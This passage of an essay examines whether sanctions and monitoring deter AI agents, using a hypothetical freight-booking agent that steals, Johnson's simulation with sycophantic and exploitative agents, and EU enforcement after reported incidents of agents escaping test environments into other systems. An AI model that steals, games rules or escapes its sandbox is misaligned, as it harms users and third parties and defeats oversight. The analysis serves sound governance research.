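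General deterrence therefore remains possible but unreliable for an agent that can read the rule. Models sometimes change their conduct in response to a stated consequence, as they did with the fines in the Cournot market and the threat of elimination in the meme game. But more likely or more severe penalties did not consistently improve their behavior, so a marketplace can't use Becker's condition to calculate a penalty that will deter Porter. Including the rule and Porter's record in every session takes little effort and may help, as long as the marketplace also limits the harm Porter can do if it ignores them.

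One such limit is to check an action before it takes effect. Sakib and colleagues trained a small model, MemeAgent, to block harmful memes before publication. It was right 97.5% of the time, against 73.7% for the best untrained model. However, its input included a label showing which memes counted as harmful, so the 97.5% may greatly overstate how well it would work without the label. On two outside collections, its accuracy was 76% and 59%.

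## Can a sanction that has never been used be shown to work?

Some sanctions have never been applied, including Ethereum's heaviest slashing penalty and the ladder of sanctions that Johnson designed for knowledge bases written by AI agents. In his simulation, the ladder never led to even a warning. A sanction that has never been used may have prevented every breach or may be useless, and the lack of use doesn't show which.

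### A ladder that never issued a warning

Johnson simulated 100 agents that review contributions to a shared knowledge base. The agents were simple scripts, not language models, and each followed one of seven patterns of behaviour. He ran two scenarios with different mixes of these patterns.

| Type | Behaviour | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Votes according to an item's true quality | 40 | 25 |
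| Lazy | Approves everything | 15 | 10 |
| Malicious | Manipulates votes | 10 | 20 |
| Broken | Fails intermittently | 10 | 10 |
| Strategic | Games the system within its rules | 10 | 15 |
| Sycophant | Agrees with the voter who has the highest reputation | 10 | 10 |
| Adaptive | Builds trust, then exploits it | 5 | 10 |

Each run lasted 500 rounds, with two new items per round and five reviewers for each item. Half of the items were good, 30% were mediocre and 20% were bad. The ladder counted an agent's breaches over the last 50 rounds. Johnson ran each scenario 30 times with different random numbers and measured precision, the share of accepted items that were good.

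He then switched off one part of the design at a time to see what it contributed.

| Version | Precision, moderate adversity | Precision, high adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Reviewers can see one another's votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| No reputation weighting | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| No sanctions | 0.826 | 0.807 |

Hiding votes until the end of voting made the largest difference, about eight percentage points. Removing the sanctions left every figure that Johnson reports, including the spread between runs, the same to the last printed digit. He explains that no agent collected enough breaches in any run to reach the first step of the ladder.

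He suggests that reputation weighting may have limited the bad behaviour by reducing offenders' influence before sanctions became necessary, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient. He thinks both may have contributed. He calls the argument that sanctions provide a safety net "speculative", but keeps the ladder because of Ostrom's design principles and the theoretical case for containment.

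The agents had few chances to offend. Each round had two items with five reviewers each, so 100 agents shared ten reviews. Over a 50-round window, an agent averaged about five reviews and one submission. An agent that broke a rule at every opportunity would therefore average about six breaches per window, one short of a ban on a ladder that bans at the seventh breach. Johnson doesn't give his thresholds, so we can't tell how close any agent came to a warning. Some of his agents, such as the lazy ones that approve everything, may not have broken any rules.

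The explanation based on reputation is less convincing. A lower voting weight makes an agent's bad votes less harmful, but the agent can still cast them, and any that break a rule can still count toward a sanction. Reputation could have kept the violation count down if offenders were also chosen less often as reviewers. The simulation assigned reviewers by a weighted random draw, but Johnson doesn't say what determined the weights.

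Johnson's runs without reputation weighting could help separate the two explanations. If reputation had been making sanctions unnecessary, agents should have started triggering them once he removed it. If agents still triggered none, the thresholds were probably too high for them. Johnson doesn't report the ladder's results for those runs separately.

For future tests he proposes longer runs, shorter windows and lower thresholds. Longer runs would help only a little, because they add windows without adding breaches to any one of them. Shorter windows would make sanctions even rarer, since a 25-round window contains only about half as many reviews. Lower thresholds or busier agents would be more likely to trigger sanctions.

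### Wrongful sanctions in runs without sanctions

Johnson also reports a false positive rate, which he defines as the share of honest and broken agents that received a sanction at the second level or above. It was 3.3% under moderate adversity and 6.8% under high adversity. Each moderate run had 50 such agents and each high-adversity run had 35, so these rates would mean about 50 wrongly sanctioned agents across the 30 moderate runs and about 71 across the 30 high-adversity runs. These figures contradict his statement that no agent reached even the first level.

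The rates are exactly the same in the runs without sanctions. Even a comparison system that accepts every item automatically has false positive rates of 4.2% and 5.1%. These figures therefore can't measure the effect of the ladder. They might count agents in quarantine, or the software might have assigned sanction levels without enforcing them. Someone would have to check the code to find out.

Johnson nevertheless describes both rates as "within acceptable bounds". A note on the evaluation's scope also lists graduated sanctions among the mechanisms the simulation tested, although he says elsewhere that it did not test them. We therefore shouldn't treat 3.3% or 6.8% as evidence of how often the ladder would punish the wrong agent. If his text is right, the true rate in these runs was zero, but that isn't reassuring either, because the ladder never acted.

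### Four explanations for a clean record

Suppose the marketplace where Porter books freight has suspended nobody for a year. At least four situations could produce that record.

| Situation | Are there breaches? | What would happen if the marketplace abolished suspensions? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect deterrence | No, because agents or operators fear suspension | Breaches would begin |
| No offenders | No, for other reasons | Nothing |
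| Failed detection | Yes, but nobody notices them | Nothing |
| Threshold too high | Yes, but too few per agent to count | Nothing |

Suspensions are preventing harm only if the explanation is deterrence. If there are no offenders now, they may still be useful later.

We can write the expected number of suspensions as

N × b × d × t,

where N is the number of bookings, b is the share that involve a breach, d is the share of breaches that the marketplace detects, and t is the share of detected breaches that lead to a suspension. If any of these factors is close to zero, there will be hardly any suspensions.

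For example, suppose Porter and its competitors make 10,000 bookings a year and steal from 1% of them. The marketplace detects a fifth of the thefts, and one detected theft in twenty leads to a suspension. That makes 100 thefts, 20 detections and, on average, one suspension a year. If suspensions occur independently, there is about a 37% chance of a year with no suspensions despite the 100 thefts.

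We can rule out deterrence in Johnson's simulation because the results were identical with and without the ladder of sanctions. Johnson suggests that a ladder might deter sophisticated agents even if it is never used, but adds that a simulation can hardly capture this effect. His agents could not have shown it, because they follow fixed patterns regardless of the rules.

### What thirty silent runs can rule out

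If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Let q be the chance that at least one sanction occurs in a run. The chance that all 30 runs pass without one is

(1 − q)<sup>30</sup>.

The probability of 30 silent runs falls to 5% when q is 9.5%, close to the 10% that the rule gives. At the usual 95% confidence level, Johnson's 30 silent runs in each scenario are therefore compatible with a ladder that acts in about one run in ten. He would need about 300 silent runs to lower the upper limit to 1%.

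The limit applies only to runs with the same agents, thresholds and level of activity. On a live platform, an agent might review hundreds of items in a window, and sanctions could be common. More runs without a sanction would also not show whether a sanction, once applied, stops an offender or blocks an honest agent.

Changing the settings until the sanction starts to act is more informative. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations that vary governance settings this way. The threshold for an automatic cut-off is 0.35 under a strict regime and 0.70 under an adaptive one, and the chance of an audit is 25% or 10%. One type of agent is called a "threshold dancer", presumably because it tries to stay just within the limits. However, each scenario has only five runs, so an event that never occurred in them could still have a true rate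 as high as 45%.

### Four claims that need separate tests

"The sanction works" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| It acts when it should | Plant breaches and see whether the sanction follows |
| It spares those it should | Replay the histories of honest and faulty agents |
| It reduces harm | Force it to act in some cases and compare them with a control group |
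| Its existence deters | Announce it to a random half of agents or operators |

The marketplace could plant breaches by running test agents that break its rules on a fixed schedule. One might commit three breaches within the window, while another spreads the same three over a longer period. The testers would check that the right notice arrives, that the marketplace refuses a suspended agent's bookings, and that the suspension stays in force after a change of model. If the marketplace suspends all 60 planted offenders, the rule of three puts its true failure rate at no more than about 5%. A real thief may be better at hiding, so this limit applies only to breaches like the planted ones.

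Replaying histories shows which agents the ladder would have punished. Johnson tested his voting system this way on data from Community Notes, X's programme in which users rate notes that add context to posts. He replayed 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes. His system agreed with the programme's decisions in 98.9% of cases, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority vote. He tested reputation weighting and hidden votes, but not sanctions.

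A marketplace could do the same with its own logs. If it replayed 300 honest histories and none led to a sanction, the true rate of mistakes could still be 1%, which would mean 100 wrongly punished agents among 10,000 honest ones. It should also replay the histories of faulty agents, such as Abba's repeated posts on Moltbook, to check that they lead to quarantine rather than a ban. Each replay is reliable only up to the first sanction, because the agent or its operator might have behaved differently afterwards.

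An experimenter has to apply a sanction to find out whether it reduces harm, which is easy in a simulation. Johnson could copy a run at round 100, suspend the malicious agents in one copy, and compare the quality of the two knowledge bases at the end. He should also let suspended agents return under new names, because his simulation has a closed population and would otherwise overstate the benefit on a platform where new identities are easy to get. The comparison should also include losses, such as the useful work that suspended agents would have done.

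A real marketplace couldn't let half of its thieves keep stealing to provide a control group. It could still randomise the penalties for minor offences, for example by assigning either a warning or a day's suspension for late delivery.

The marketplace could test deterrence while applying the same ladder of penalties to every agent. At the start of each session, a random half of the agents would see a notice of the rules and the penalties. The other half would see a notice of the rules alone, so that a difference in breaches couldn't be due to the reminder of the rules. If including the penalties cut the share of agents that breach from 4% to 2%, the marketplace would need about 1,140 agents in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

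Those agents would have to be independent. A thousand copies of Porter would probably react in much the same way, so they would count for little more than one agent. The marketplace should therefore randomise by operator. It could also send a separate notice to an independently chosen half of the operators, to find out whether any deterrence comes from the agent or from the people who run it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game comes close to a test of an unused threat. Copies of Llama cooperated and hardly ever punished one another. If the researchers hadn't also tried a weaker punishment, they could easily have mistaken this cooperation for perfect deterrence.

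Ruan and Zhang expect a different pattern in AgentCity, where each agent's owner bears its sanctions. One of their pre-registered predictions is that sanctions will occur early and then become rarer as owners learn from the consequences. They also say what would count against some of their predictions. For instance, they expect agents without governance to complete fewer than 40% of the project's milestones, and would conclude that governance is unnecessary if those agents completed more than 60%.

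A decline in sanctions would be more informative than a complete absence of them, because at least some sanctions would have occurred. But sanctions could also decline because the worst agents had left or because offenders had become better at avoiding detection. Planted breaches could test whether detection had become less reliable, and the marketplace could check whether individual owners' agents had improved.

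### Drills and deliberate faults

Engineers face a similar problem with emergency equipment. A backup generator can develop a fault while it stands idle, and nobody will notice until the power fails. Hospitals start their generators regularly because a year without a power cut does not show that they work.

The same calculation applies to the software behind a ban. Suppose ordinary updates break it about once a year on average, without any visible sign. If nobody tests it for three years, the chance that it is broken at the end is

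1 − e<sup>−3</sup>,

or about 95%. If the marketplace tests it every month and repairs any fault, it will be broken only about 4% of the time.

In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose. The best-known example is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down some of the company's servers during working hours, so that engineers can see whether the service copes while they are there to fix it. A marketplace could take a test agent through every step of its ladder of sanctions once a month, from the first warning to the ban, and then try to bring it back with a new model or a copied credential.

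Airports use planted threats to test detection. Some X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary luggage, because screeners might otherwise go for months without seeing a weapon. In 2015, the American press reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The daily records of a checkpoint that missed so much would have shown few threats.

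In a drill, the test agent mustn't take real customers' money, and the people or programs that review breaches shouldn't know which cases are planted. Even a perfect drill shows only that the marketplace can ban an agent, not that it would ban a firm that brings in a tenth of its revenue.

### Threats that work without being carried out

On a different view, a sanction can go unused because it works. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a promise has to be kept when it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. The ideal threat is therefore never carried out, and the number of times a sanction has been used would be a poor measure of its success.

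Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a related idea for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, where a regulator deals with most cases. The pyramid rises through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the suspension and loss of a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better if everyone knows that the regulator can use the penalties at the top.

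This is a good reason not to dismiss a ban merely because nobody has received one, but it doesn't support Johnson's result, because not even the lowest step of Johnson's ladder was used. In the pyramid, the lower steps are used constantly, which shows everyone that the regulator is watching and can escalate.

The argument also makes demands on whoever receives the threat. They have to know about it, believe it, and be able to change their conduct in response. We can add belief to Becker's condition. If c is the chance, in the offender's opinion, that the enforcer would actually apply the penalty after detecting a breach, the threat deters when

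c × p × f > g.

Suppose Porter's firm could gain 20 from a theft, the penalty is 100, and the chance of detection is one in two. The threat works only if c, the firm's estimate of the chance that a detected theft will be punished, is above 0.4. If the firm watches the marketplace overlook several obvious breaches and lowers c from 0.5 to 0.3, the threat stops working even though the rule hasn't changed.

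An operator can meet these demands, but a stateless agent may know the penalty for theft and have no evidence of whether the marketplace ever enforces it. Schelling observed that a person can sometimes defeat a threat by being out of reach when it is made. An operator that deletes the marketplace's notice puts its agent out of reach in this way, but the operator still knows what the notice said.

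Marketplaces can make an unused threat more believable. If a program applies the ban automatically, the offender has less reason to hope that the marketplace will waive it to protect its revenue. Publishing the results of drills would also help, since operators could see that the ban works before anyone is banned.

People could use this argument to defend any sanction that has never been used, so we need other evidence to support it, such as a change in behaviour when someone introduces the threat, withdraws it or makes it more severe. The experiments with language models are discouraging, because raising the stated chance of punishment didn't reliably make the models more careful. The argument is stronger for companies, because they have lawyers to read the threat and money to lose.

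### The EU's unused fines

The European Union has a large unused threat of this kind. Its AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most language-model agents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

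The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists giving the Commission misleading answers and refusing it access to a model for evaluation as grounds for a fine.

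As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently fined nobody under this power, but it had used the lower steps of its own pyramid. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision as very cooperative until August. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

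In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November and had not imposed any penalty. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

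We can't conclude much from four months without a fine, because investigations take time. There would probably be no fines yet even if breaches were common and the Commission knew about them. The attack on Hugging Face in July doesn't show that the threat failed, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone yet. OpenAI's incident of 20 September happened after the Commission gained that power, but we can't tell from one incident how many others the threat may have prevented. OpenAI hadn't chosen that breach by weighing a gain against a fine, so the threat could have helped only by making the company take more precautions beforehand.

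The threat also has to be believable, and its legal reach is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends. It exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them and to report serious incidents.

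Bloomberg notes that a fine could also have political repercussions, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A provider might conclude that the Commission will hesitate to use its full power.

Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion thinks that the Commission has a 50% chance of discovering a breach and, if it does, a 10% chance of imposing the maximum fine of €600 million. The expected fine is then €30 million. If a safeguard cost €50 million a year, the threat of the fine alone would not justify it. A first fine could raise every provider's estimate of the chance of being fined if it survived a court challenge, or lower it if a court struck it down.

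Detection is another weak point. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents themselves, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have discovered them. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office could test its evaluators by asking a willing provider to plant a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the evaluators find it.

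The Commission can't announce the law to a random half of providers, but it can test the lower steps. Some of its first requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. Providers of new models have had to publish these summaries since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them for not doing so. If most of the companies now publish, the unused fine may be part of the reason, or the formal request alone might have been enough. The Office could test this by varying how prominently its next letters mention the fine and comparing how many companies comply.
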